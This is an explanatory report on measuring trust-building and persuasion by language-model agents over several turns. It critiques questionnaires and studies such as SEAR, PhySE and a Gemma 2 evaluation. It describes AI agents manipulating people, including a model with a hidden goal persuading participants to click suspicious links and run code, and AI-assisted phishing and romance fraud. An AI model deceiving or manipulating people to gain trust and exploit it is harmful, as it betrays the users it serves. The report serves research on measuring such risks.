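# Multi-turn persuasion by language-model agents: how trust-building in conversation is measured and where it breaks down

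## What persuasion over several turns is, and the argument that it is dangerous

In multi-turn persuasion, a language-model agent tries to change what a person believes or does over the course of a conversation. In experiments, chatbots have argued with people about politics, asked them for donations and steered their choices about money and health. Criminals use the same technology to write to fraud victims. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models commit to assess (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026, *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*). One worry specific to conversation is that an agent might win a person's trust before asking for something.

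A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that run on such a model and carry out complex tasks on their own. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, with a memory and sometimes with tools such as a messaging account. The persuader is the human or machine that tries to change a belief or obtain an action, and the target is the person it addresses. In this report, a turn is one message by one party, but some researchers count a message and its reply together as one turn. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) counts this way, so the median conversation of six turns in its experiments contained about twelve messages.

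### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

In their review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) define persuasion as influence that works through the target's own thinking and that the target can in principle resist. Suppose a neighbour wants you to sign a petition for a lower speed limit. If she shows you the accident figures for your street, she is using rational persuasion, an open appeal to evidence and argument. If she reminds you how much she did for you when you were ill, so that refusing feels shameful, she is manipulating you by exploiting a weak point in the way people decide. If she tells you that the whole street has signed when nobody has, she is deceiving you, which Jones and Bergen class as manipulation by means of a false belief.

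Suppose instead that she threatens to report your unlicensed garage unless you sign. That is coercion, not persuasion, because it makes refusing worse for you without changing your opinion of the speed limit. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) separates the concepts in much the same way, by whether the influencing party gives reasons, gives false premises or threatens bad consequences.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Jones and Bergen follow a common view that manipulation is covert. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that nagging and guilt trips usually count as manipulation, although the target can hardly fail to notice them. The neighbour's reminder is such a case, since you may see exactly what she is doing and sign anyway. Ordinary definitions of deception also require an intent to mislead, and researchers dispute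 whether a language model can have one. Jones and Bergen therefore use "deception" even when a model's error misleads someone by accident, and reserve "strategic deception" for cases in which the falsehoods depend on instructions or rewards.

The categories also mix in practice. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and also shames the client's body. If the client then exercises more, it is hard to tell whether the evidence or the shaming caused the change. For this reason, most experiments measure persuasion as a whole. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) counted manipulative cues in a model's messages separately from changes in people's beliefs and behaviour, and found that the frequency of the cues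 did not consistently predict the changes.

### What a conversation allows

A persuader in conversation can ask what the other person thinks, while the writer of a leaflet has to guess. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model can question the target, store the answers, and hold an argument back until it has enough information to present it well. If you tell the neighbour that nobody will enforce the new limit, she can answer that objection and skip the accident figures. El-Sayed and colleagues add that long exchanges allow persuasion in steps so small that the target may not notice them.

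A conversation also lets the persuader delay the request. Romance-baiting fraud depends on this delay. The fraudster builds an emotional bond over weeks or months of messages, then steers the victim into a fake investment. This is a form of social engineering, which means manipulating people, instead of breaking into machines, to obtain information, access or money. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders of such operations. In one division they mapped, of about 300 people, 87% worked on first contact and trust-building, and a small group of senior operators then took over to extract the money.

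*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversation with a single 200-word message on British political issues. With GPT-4.5, conversation moved opinion by 3.6 points more than the message did on a 100-point scale, a 52% larger effect. With GPT-4o, the gain was 2.9 points, or 41%. These differences are substantial, but they can't be attributed to answering objections alone, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and gave people far more material than 200 words can hold. The persuader also asked only for agreement with an opinion, so the study did not test what happens when a persuader waits a week before making a request.

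### Three kinds of study

In the most direct kind of study, people talk to a real system. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, recruited 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They either discussed public policy, finance or health with a language model or read information cards. They then reported their beliefs and faced choices with real consequences, one of which involved money. A study like this can show that a conversation changed people, but it cannot expose them to serious harm, which Akbulut and colleagues give as a reason for measuring milder outcomes.

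Other researchers ask people to act out a scenario. In *SEAR*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 60 participants alternate between attacker and target in 180 staged social conversations. In some of them, a language model advised the attacker through augmented-reality glasses, which overlay text and images on the wearer's view. Afterwards the targets answered questions such as whether they would pick up a phone call from the person they had met. Acting lets researchers study face-to-face fraud without defrauding anyone. But participants who also play the attacker know that the encounter is a simulated attack, and they risk nothing by answering yes on a questionnaire.

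Finally, one language model can play the persuader while another plays the person being persuaded, as a simulated target. The score may come from the belief the target reports, from a third model that acts as judge, or from a rule such as whether the target paid. Researchers can run thousands of these conversations cheaply and include scams that they could not ethically try on people. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) explains that automated tests can reveal persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but that the effect of those arguments depends on who reads them, in what setting and for how long.

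### How to read the results

Experiments on people usually rely on random assignment. A computer randomly decides who talks to the persuader and who joins the control group, which does something else. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a later difference between them comes either from the conversation or from chance. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, everyone rated a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

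The choice of control affects what a result means. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards that favoured one side, so their comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

The effect size is the distance between the groups at the end, which researchers give in percentage points on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders in the 2026 experiments included 56 elite debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. People who talked to these debaters finished 8.3 points closer to the debater's position than the control group, and people who talked to an AI finished a further 4.6 points closer. Percentage points can also express a difference between shares of people. Among participants who had at first opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked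 to people, depending on the group of human persuaders.

Studies that use different scales are usually compared in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an effect of 0.36 standard deviations for a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person after that conversation was more favorable to the chatbot's position than about 64% of the control group.

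Researchers can also pool results that are expressed in standard deviations. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined twelve comparisons of language models with human persuaders and found almost no difference (0.02 standard deviations). Their search ended in May 2025, and in the later experiments with elite debaters, newer models were clearly more persuasive than the humans.

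A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. At that threshold, about one in twenty tests of a nonexistent effect will be significant by chance, so a study with many tests is likely to produce some false positives. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates for individual human persuaders and compared each with the AI's average. Three were significantly more persuasive than the AI at the 0.05 level. If the humans had only equalled the AI, chance would have produced about sixteen such results, so these three are not evidence that any of the humans was better than the AI.

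A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of a study. The AI led the debaters by 4.6 points, with an interval from 3.1 to 6.1. The debaters then received about eight hours of coaching, and their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. That range includes both zero and two points, so the coaching may have had no effect or may have raised persuasiveness by two points. A result that is "not significant" therefore doesn't show that there was no effect, especially in small studies, whose intervals are wide.

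### The argument for danger

Suppose that Dana, a new acquaintance from an online forum, writes to you every day for a week. Dana asks how your job interview went, remembers that your mother is in hospital, and wants nothing from you. On the seventh day Dana recommends an app and asks you to install it. Dana is an agent, and you do not know this. The argument that such conversations are dangerous has four premises:

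1. Conversation with an agent raises the target's trust, meaning the target's willingness to be vulnerable to the agent in the expectation of good conduct.
2. Raised trust makes the target comply with later requests.
3. What researchers measure in studies carries over to requests with real stakes.
4. The agent's artificial nature does not undo the effect.

If all four premises are true, anyone who runs such agents can win the trust of a great many people at little cost and then use it against them. Any one of the premises can be false even if the other three are true.

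You might enjoy the week and still trust Dana no more at the end than at the start. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions, one after another, with an AI assistant. Reliance on its advice was high in the early rounds, did not grow with experience, and fell only when participants learned that the advice had been wrong. Advice on puzzles is very different from friendship, so the result does not refute the first premise for a case like Dana's. But it does show that harm can occur without trust building up, since participants who got no feedback still followed a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time.

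Trust might also rise without changing what you do. You could be fond of Dana and still refuse, because you never install software that a stranger recommends. Or you might install the app because Dana gave good reasons, in which case the week of friendship made no difference. Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long texting study that closely resembles this example, including the request to install a harmless app. Trust and compliance were both higher on average for the agent than for human partners, but this does not establish that the trust produced the compliance.

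The evidence is mixed on whether AI persuasion works when the stakes are real. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children, so AI can persuade people even when money is involved. But donating to a known charity is much safer than giving an unknown app access to your phone. The influence may also be weaker in everyday use. In the experiment on universal basic income, eight weeks of covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use had little effect, although the single open conversation had worked. One explanation in the paper is that persuasive exchanges rarely came up, which would not be a problem for a persistent correspondent like Dana.

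As for the fourth premise, something about Dana may strike you as off. *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering* (Bi, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the source of the staged encounters described above, reports that the interaction could seem "occasionally artificial", even though a person was speaking and the model only made suggestions. In the week-long texting study, some participants briefly wondered whether their partner was human. A stilted phrase might make you like Dana a little less. If you discover that Dana isn't a real person, you could end the acquaintance before the request arrives, or you could still be willing to try the app if you are used to taking recommendations from chatbots.

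## Trust, rapport and credibility: three things that questionnaires measure

The argument that persuasive agents are dangerous starts from the premise that conversation with an agent raises the target's trust. Researchers usually test this with a questionnaire after the conversation. But questionnaires with "trust" in their titles contain questions about different things, such as whether the other person keeps promises, whether the chat was pleasant, and whether the respondent gives a real name online. A high score can therefore mean several things, only some of which are relevant to whether the target will later do what the agent asks.

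### Definitions

Trust, as the first premise uses the word, is a willingness to be vulnerable because you expect the other party to behave well. Suppose a colleague asks to borrow £50. If you lend it because you expect her to repay you, you are trusting her. You can lend the money without trusting her if you first take her £200 watch as security, since you lose nothing if she never pays.

Rapport is the ease and closeness that two parties feel in conversation. Liking is broader because it can be one-sided and needs no conversation. For example, you can like a singer you have never met.

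Credibility is how competent and honest the target thinks the persuader is. The target can hold this opinion without risking anything. Jones and colleagues list likeability, expertise and trustworthiness among the features of a source that make its messages more persuasive. But likeability is best treated separately from credibility, because people often like someone whose word they doubt.

Reliance means acting on advice, whatever one feels about its source. An observer can see reliance directly, but has to infer trust, rapport and credibility from what people say or do.

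### Three hard cases

Most drivers follow a navigation app without liking it. If you follow one to the airport and expect the route to be right, you are vulnerable, because a wrong turn could make you miss your flight. Whether this counts as trust depends on whether "good conduct" can apply to a route calculator. You clearly believe the app is accurate, though, which is the competence half of credibility. If the app is the only map in the car, you may lack even that belief and follow it while expecting mistakes.

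Suppose a charming friend exaggerates every story. You enjoy his company but check everything he tells you before repeating it, so rapport is high and credibility is low. You might still trust him with your spare keys, because exaggerating stories is little evidence that he would rob you.

The last case is a tax adviser who is always in debt. You find her credible on any tax question, and you rely on her. You trust her with your tax return, where a mistake would cost you a fine, but you don't trust her to repay a loan. The question "Do you trust your adviser?" therefore has no single answer. Bauer and Freitag, in *Measuring Trust*, argue for replacing such broad questions with more specific ones about what people expect in a series of situations. For a chatbot, these might include whether you would believe its account of a news story, tell it a secret, or send money on its recommendation.

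### The main questionnaires

Psychologists call each question or statement in a questionnaire an item. Respondents typically rate their agreement with each item from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages the ratings.

The Specific Interpersonal Trust Scale, which Cynthia Johnson-George and Walter Swap published in 1982, measures trust in one particular person. Gressel and colleagues used six of its items in their week-long texting study. Three items on reliableness concern whether the partner would do a promised favour, keep commitments and turn up to a planned meeting. Three on emotional trust concern whether respondents could talk freely, confide in the partner, and not worry that the partner would exploit knowledge of what hurts them. The last item comes close to the definition of trust because it describes both being vulnerable to someone and expecting them not to take advantage.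 None of the six concerns money, factual claims or advice. People who have only texted for a week also have little evidence about whether their partner turns up to meetings, so their answers on reliableness are largely guesses based on a general impression.

The Virtual Environment Interpersonal Trust Scale has a misleading name, because only four of its twenty items deal mainly with other people. Usta (2012) developed it with 343 adult users of social networking sites, in *Virtual Environment Interpersonal Trust Scale Validity and Reliability Study*. Nine items, grouped as virtual honesty, concern the respondent's own openness, such as whether they defend their political opinions online and give their real name and age. Another seven, grouped as virtual negativity, cover behavior such as swearing and posting friends' photos without permission. The last four, on distrust, concern online friends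 in general. A person who trusts nobody could therefore still score high on virtual honesty by defending their political opinions under their real name. Gressel and colleagues used a three-item version that did mention the partner, but one item still concerned whether the respondent's opinions on WhatsApp matched their real-life opinions.

Rapport has its own instrument, the Connection During Conversations Scale. Okabe-Miyamoto, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the experience of social connection within specific social interactions*, asked 351 people to describe a recent conversation and then rate 53 statements about it. They kept the statements that clustered most clearly, and after further studies arrived at fourteen. These cover four topics:

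- shared reality, such as feeling in tune with the other person or seeing the world alike
- the partner's responsiveness, such as seeming to care and to understand
- the respondent's own interest and attention
- how the conversation felt, such as whether it was tiring or the respondent longed for it to end

When the same people described new conversations one to three months later, their scores correlated only weakly with their earlier ones, at about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A weak correlation is desirable in a measure of particular conversations, since a measure of sociable personalities should have been more stable. But no item covers whether the other person is honest or whether the respondent would do something for them, so a charming friend would score very well even if the respondent didn't trust them.

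The texting study used a different version of the scale. It included items about feeling more positive after the chats and feeling less lonely, neither of which is among the published fourteen. The evidence that Okabe-Miyamoto and colleagues gathered for their scale therefore does not automatically apply to the adapted version.

The older Interpersonal Trust Scale, by the psychologist Julian Rotter, measures a person's trust in people generally. Its items concern whether most people keep their promises, whether salespeople describe their products honestly, and whether it is wise to be cautious with strangers. Because it measures a general disposition, it can't show what someone thinks of the partner they have just talked to. General trust may itself have several parts. In *Towards a unified measure of general interpersonal trust*, Hoang, Tanner and colleagues (2024) gave 155 people six common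 scales and found that the items fell into six groups, which they later reduced to four: confidence in others, and beliefs about their reliability, honesty and trustworthiness.

Papers often defend a scale by reporting Cronbach's alpha, a number that normally lies between 0 and 1 and rises when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. Alpha is 0.91 or more for the connection scale in every sample, and between 0.74 and 0.84 for the three parts of Usta's scale. These values are respectable, but they show only that answers to the items correlate. Answers to fourteen questions about enjoying a conversation will correlate strongly even if none of the questions measures trust.

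### Warmth and competence

Social psychologists have a simpler scheme for first impressions, the stereotype content model of Susan Fiske and colleagues, in which people judge others mainly on warmth (friendliness and good intentions) and competence (ability). In typical items, such as those in *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust*, respondents say whether a classmate seems friendly or competent. Credibility involves both dimensions, because ability belongs to competence while honesty is closer to warmth. *Observer Perceptions* also divides trust into an affect-based part, which comes from emotional ties, and a cognition-based part, which comes from evidence that someone is capable and dependable.

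In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested which chatbot traits affect trust and which affect closeness. Anthropomorphism means attributing a human-like mind to something non-human. Their 115 participants, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, knew they were talking to an AI. For 58 of them, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. For the other 57, the researchers varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or wants) and affective empathy (sharing someone's feelings).

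The two traits each had a minimal, a medium and a maximal level, which gives nine combinations. Every participant had two exchanges with the AI in each combination, for slightly more than 2,000 exchanges in total. After each pair of exchanges, participants answered one question about how much they trusted the AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. To measure closeness, the researchers asked them which of seven pictures of two circles, ranging from fully separate to almost merged, best matched their relationship with the AI.

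| Trait raised from minimal to maximal | Change in trust (points) | Change in closeness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | +0.41 |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +0.76 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.24 |
| Affective empathy | no significant change | +0.27 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, while warmth had the larger effect on closeness. Affective empathy made people feel slightly closer to the chatbot but did not detectably change their trust in it. In the group where warmth and competence varied, people who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle felt closer to the AI than people who discussed biology or history (2.5 points versus 1.7), but their trust did not differ significantly.

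These results are good evidence that trust ratings and closeness can move separately, but weaker evidence about what causes trust. Someone who has just asked a chatbot about biology probably reads "How much do you trust this AI?" as "Do you believe its answers?", which is a question about credibility. A chatbot that answers incompetently is unlikely to score well on that. Most of the gains also came between the minimal and medium levels, so the study shows the harm done by a cold or incapable chatbot more clearly than any benefit from an exceptionally charming one. Ratings taken after two exchanges are also weak evidence about trust that builds up over a week.

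The result for cognitive empathy has a further problem. Kadambi and colleagues checked whether participants noticed the differences between versions. Raising cognitive empathy from minimal to maximal increased its rating by only 0.31 points, but increased the rating for competence by 0.80. Trust may therefore have risen because the answers seemed more competent, rather than because participants felt understood.

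### Inferring trust from advice

The judge-advisor design avoids the word "trust" altogether. A participant, the judge, gives an answer, receives advice, and answers again. Suppose you estimate that a jar holds 200 sweets. An advisor says 300, and you settle on 250. You have moved 50 of the 100 sweets that separated you from the advisor, so your score is 0.5:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

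A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. Researchers have used this design for decades to study how people treat human advisors.

Jones and colleagues adapted it to conversation in their study of consistently wrong assistants. Before the five discussions, participants answered 30 questions with two possible answers each and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. After each discussion, which lasted up to five minutes, they again answered the question they had just discussed. The researchers recorded whether participants ended up with the advisor's answer and how far their confidence had moved towards it. The confidence measure picks up influence that a count of changed answers would miss. For example, a participant who was 80% sure of answer A might still choose A after the advisor argues for B, but be only 55% sure.

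The design measures reliance, however, which has causes other than trust. Someone with no idea of the answer may take advice from anybody. In a preliminary test, 90 students got only 47% of these questions right, slightly worse than guessing, and in the first two experiments the last discussion was about the question on which the participant had felt least sure. A judge may also find the advisor's explanation convincing without having any opinion of the advisor. Jones and colleagues examined this by giving some participants a hint that named an answer without any reasons. Conversations with the language model moved people substantially more than the hints did, which suggests that the content of the discussion mattered and not only its source.

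### Three measurement faults

Some researchers ask participants about their earlier trust only after the conversation is over. Suppose Ben would have rated his chat partner 3 out of 5 on the first day and would give 4 on the last, a rise of one point. If researchers ask him about both days at the end, he may remember the first day as colder than it was and say 2, which doubles the measured rise. Or he may believe he thought just as well of his partner from the start and say 4, which reduces the measured rise to zero.

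Gressel and colleagues had a related problem. Their questionnaire before the study covered only personal background and messaging habits. For a baseline, they used questions about trust in people generally, which participants answered in the final survey, when a week of friendly messages might already have changed their answers. The baseline also concerned strangers and salespeople, while the score compared with it concerned the partner. A participant who rates people in general 2 and the partner 4 has not necessarily gained two points of trust, because they might have rated the partner 4 on the first evening. The comparison between the agent and the human partners does not have this weakness, because participants answered the same questions about both at the same time.

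A different fault is to average scales that measure different things. Imagine two partners rated from 1 to 5:

| | Reliableness | Connection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner A | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Partner B | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

A resembles the charming friend, and B is someone you could count on, but their averages are identical. The average can also rise because of connection alone. If A's connection score had risen from 3 to 5 while reliableness stayed at 2, the average would have risen by a full point, and a researcher who calls the average "trust" would report that trust had grown. Gressel and colleagues combined their scales for reliableness, emotional trust, online trust and connection into one overall trust score. The agent's lead was statistically significant for emotional trust and connection but not for reliableness or online trust, so the overall score makes the advantage look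 more general than the separate results do.

Finally, researchers can easily mistake a high trust rating for willingness to act. Suppose that 100 people talk to a chatbot and 80 of them rate it as trustworthy. The chatbot then asks everyone to install an app, and 25 people do. If 20 of these come from the 80 who trusted it and 5 from the other 20, the rate is 25% in both groups, and the rating did not predict compliance. If 24 come from the trusting group and 1 from the other, the rates are 30% and 5%, and the rating predicted compliance well. The totals are the same in both cases, so researchers need to record both the rating and the action for each person to tell them apart.

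An early Google DeepMind test of chatbot rapport did not link rapport to compliance, because the company tested requests in separate tasks. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) describes a study called Charm Offensive, in which people and a chatbot played old friends catching up after a long time. Afterwards, 80% of participants agreed that they had felt a personal connection with the Gemma 2 model, 75% wanted to speak to it again, and 65% found it trustworthy. In other tasks, the same model posed as a learning assistant with a hidden goal. It persuaded 34% of participants to click a suspicious link, 9% to look up a researcher's email address and 11% to run unreadable code in their browser. The model also tried to persuade people to give part of a £20 bonus to charity, but the study did not detect that they gave more than people whom the researchers asked without a chatbot.

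The gap between 80% and 34% does not prove that rapport is useless to a persuader, because the requests did not follow the friendly role-play. The clicks do not prove that participants trusted the chatbot, either. *Gemma 2* attributes them largely to the trusted setting of a study on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The results for three older Google models add some reason for doubt. Across all four models, the share of people who felt a personal connection ranged from 65% to 82%, while the share who found the model trustworthy ranged only from 63% to 69%. Gemini 1.0 Pro had the lowest score for connection but got the most people to click the link, at 43%.

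## Stated willingness: what people say they would do after the conversation

A trust rating doesn't measure what the target would do, so many researchers ask about that directly. Stated willingness is what a target says they would do if asked. Suppose you chat with someone at a conference, and a researcher then asks whether you would take a phone call from that person. Saying "probably" is stated willingness, while taking the call when it comes the next day is observed compliance.

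Asking people what they would do is quicker than observing what they do. One questionnaire can cover a phone call, a link and a loan in a minute, whereas observing all three means staging each of them. Asking also harms nobody, since a researcher can ask whether someone would send £500 to a new acquaintance without taking any money. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) notes that many studies of AI persuasion measure only the attitudes and intentions that people report, and these advantages help explain why.

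Hölbling and colleagues suggest that stated intentions may be more tangible evidence of persuasion than ratings of how effective a message seems, which are all that some studies collect. Such ratings may overstate persuasion, because people like to give respectable answers and the situation is hypothetical. But a question about what you would do is hypothetical too, and people don't always do what they say.

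*Words or Deeds?* (2026), a study of how language models predict people's decisions from dialogue, cites several examples from earlier research. In online conversations about charity, some people agreed to donate and then gave less or nothing. On a high-stakes game show, contestants who made conditional or implicit promises cooperated less than those who promised outright, which suggests that a "probably" deserves less weight than a "definitely". In another experiment, observers could tell promises from empty talk but overestimated how often people kept their promises. Researchers could easily overestimate follow-through in the same way when they read questionnaire answers.

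### What the SEAR study asked

SEAR, the study of staged encounters with smart glasses, is a useful case because its main results are all stated willingness. Its 60 participants took turns as attacker and target in settings such as coffee shops and networking events, and their 180 conversations fell into three conditions:

- an unaided conversation
- a conversation in which smart glasses and a language model gave the attacker information about the target
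- a conversation with the full system, in which an agent also suggested what the attacker could say next, beginning with small talk and moving on to shared interests

The study therefore tests human persuaders with an AI prompter, not an AI that persuades on its own.

Afterwards, the targets answered a questionnaire. Bi and colleagues asked whether they would open photo links from the person, add the person as a friend on an app such as WeChat, open the person's text messages and pick up the person's phone calls. After conversations with the full system, the answers were as follows:

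| Action | "Definitely" | "Probably" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open photo links | 40.0% | 53.3% | 93.3% |
| Accept as a friend on an app | 43.3% | 50.0% | 93.3% |
| Open text messages | 45.0% | 46.7% | 91.7% |
| Answer a phone call | 35.0% | 50.0% | 85.0% |

The targets also rated their trust in the other person from 1 to 5. According to Bi and colleagues, 76.7% gave a 4 or 5 after the conversation.

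Bi and colleagues conclude from questionnaire answers that 93.3% of participants were "susceptible to email phishing", meaning they could be tricked by email into giving away information or access, often through a link to a fake website. The study did not count clicks, although Yu and colleagues list "93.3% phishing link clicks" in their description of the SEAR dataset. The dataset contains recordings, information about the targets, the suggested dialogue and the questionnaire answers.

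### From "I would answer" to a successful fraud

The SEAR questionnaire covers whether people would answer a call from someone they had just met for coffee, but not whether they would fall for a fraud. Most people would answer, and they lose nothing by doing so. The danger begins when the caller asks for something. If, for example, 85% of targets answer, 10% of those believe a false story, and half of the believers send money, about 4% of targets lose money. Answering matters much less than believing in this example. If 20% believed the story instead of 10%, the number of victims would double, but if everyone answered, it would rise by less than a fifth.

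In the version they published at an AI conference in March 2026, Bi and colleagues divide such an attack into two steps. The attacker wins trust face to face, then exploits the target by phone, text message or email. They studied only the first step, so their results concern whether an attacker would get the chance to try a fraud, not whether the fraud would work. The question about photo links comes closest to a real danger, because opening a malicious link can be harmful in itself. But the question didn't mention email or anything suspicious, so a participant who said yes may have been thinking of ordinary photos.

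Bi and colleagues also report the willingness figures only for the full system, so there is no comparison group. If 80% of people would answer a call after an ordinary chat, SEAR added 5 percentage points, but if only 30% would, it added 55. The published figures fit either case. Many participants may have been easy-going anyway, since 80% said they would have been willing to have the conversation without the glasses. But that question was about talking, so it can't replace the missing figures on calls and links.

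Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested real phishing emails in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. They found that 54% of people who received personalised emails from an automated AI system clicked the link, compared with 12% in a control group, a difference of 42 percentage points. SEAR has no comparison group, so readers cannot calculate a similar difference.

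Participants who had already played the attacker also knew that the encounter was staged, and the questionnaire asked whether SEAR had added depth to the conversation. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that let participants guess what the researchers hope to find, and a helpful participant might respond to them by saying yes to everything. Playing the attacker could instead make people more suspicious, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. In either case, the "attacker" was a fellow participant in a supervised study, so it was reasonable to be willing to take that person's call.

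### Did trust rise?

The evidence on trust is weak for a different reason. Participants rated their earlier trust only after the conversation, so faulty memories may have distorted the measured change. Both trust questions are also printed as "How much do you trust the person before you have the conversation?" This possible error appears in the 2025 papers and the 2026 conference version. Participants answered the two questions differently, so they probably saw the right wording or guessed what the second question meant, but the publications don't include enough information to confirm this.

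The reported numbers are also inconsistent. Bi and colleagues compare the 26.7% of participants who had strong trust before the conversation with the 76.7% who trusted the person afterwards, but the first figure includes only those who chose 5, while the second supposedly includes those who chose 4 or 5. If both 4 and 5 count as trust, 55% already trusted the other person before the conversation. The chart in the conference version gives a different figure for trust afterwards, 93.4% (36.7% chose 5 and 56.7% chose 4). The share of trusting participants therefore rose by about 22 points according to the text and about 38 points according to the chart.

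The 76.7% figure may be a copying mistake, since it is also the share of participants who rated their experience with SEAR as "very good". The chart implies that average trust rose from about 3.3 to 4.3. Even if the chart is correct, the study does not show how much of this rise SEAR caused, because trust might also have risen after a friendly conversation without it.

### PhySE and a defence against it

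A follow-up system, PhySE, starts faster than SEAR and has no fixed sequence of conversation stages. It chooses between building rapport, building credibility and making a request, using a running estimate of the target's trust. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PhySE*, report 360 conversations among 60 participants, who rated their experience in six settings from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good):

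| Setting | Average experience |
|---|---|
| Unaided conversation | 3.03 |
| Glasses and a language model | 4.13 |
| SEAR | 4.73 |
| PhySE | 4.83 |
| PhySE without its specially trained model | 2.93 |
| PhySE without its psychological agent | 3.00 |

PhySE cut the average time needed to profile the target from 43.3 to 10.5 seconds. The average delay of the agent that suggests what to say rose from 2.8 to 5.8 seconds, although it became more predictable. The attacker waits for the profile only once and can do so before the conversation starts, whereas the suggestions are delayed while the two people are talking. PhySE therefore clearly starts faster, but it is less clear that it makes the conversation flow better.

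PhySE's average experience rating was only 0.10 points higher than SEAR's. Fifty of the 60 participants gave PhySE the top mark, compared with 46 for SEAR. If the ratings had come from two separate groups of 60, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.06 to 0.26, which includes zero. Yu and colleagues also report that PhySE scored higher than SEAR on willingness to open links and messages, accept friend requests and answer calls. They do not compare either system's willingness scores with those for unaided conversation, so the gap in the evidence from the SEAR study remains.

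The two studies probably had the same participants, and the later one probably reused ratings from the earlier one. Both groups had 28 men and 32 women aged 23 to 62, with an average age of 34 and peaks in the age distribution at 25 and 32. The average ratings for SEAR and for unaided conversation also match to the second decimal place, as do their standard deviations. Two independent groups would be very unlikely to agree so closely.

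Reusing data is common and does not mean that anyone invented results, but PhySE is not an independent confirmation of SEAR. Together, the two studies cover 60 people, not 120. The reuse may also affect the comparison between the systems. If participants rated SEAR in 2025 and PhySE months later, they had more practice by then and might have known their partners better. Either could account for a difference of a tenth of a point.

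Both versions of PhySE with one part removed scored more than a point below the simpler combination of glasses and a language model, which has neither of PhySE's special parts. They also scored slightly below a conversation with no technology. Yu and colleagues take the drop from 4.83 as evidence that both parts contribute to the quality of the conversation. The scores do suggest that PhySE works badly when either part is missing, but they don't show that each part adds almost two points to an ordinary system.

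*UNSEEN* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, tests a defence that blocks the glasses, the language model and the agent from using information about protected people. It again describes 60 people with the same ages and genders, and it repeats SEAR's willingness percentages. It labels the top two answers "very likely" and "likely", whereas the earlier papers use "definitely" and "probably". It is unclear which words the participants saw, and this matters because "definitely" is a firmer commitment than "very likely".

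With the defence switched on, all 60 participants said they were unlikely or very unlikely to do any of the four things, including answering a phone call. After SEAR, 85% said they would take a call. This comparison doesn't show how many people would take a call after a normal conversation, because the defence seems to have made the conversations much worse than talking without any technology. Participants rated their experience with the blocked version at 1.12, compared with 3.03 for an unaided conversation. The unanimous refusal is also surprising for something as ordinary as a phone call, and may mean that participants were judging the technology more than the person.

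### A design that would make the answers informative

Stated willingness would be much more useful if researchers randomly assigned targets to an unaided or an assisted conversation and asked both groups the same questions. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) shows the benefit of a comparison group. People who talked to a chatbot that gave personalised climate advice reported stronger intentions to take effective action. People who searched the web learned about the impact of different actions, but their intentions did not change, so spending a few minutes on the topic can't explain the chatbot's effect. The study could not establish whether anyone's behaviour changed.

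Comparing two groups also cancels out exaggeration if both groups exaggerate equally. Suppose 70% of people say yes after an assisted conversation and 50% after an unaided one. If the true share is 20 points lower in both groups, the difference is still 20 points. The difference would be wrong only if one kind of conversation made people exaggerate more, for instance because a charming partner left them eager to please. The groups also need to be large enough. With 60 people in each, a difference between 85% and 70% would only just be statistically significant.

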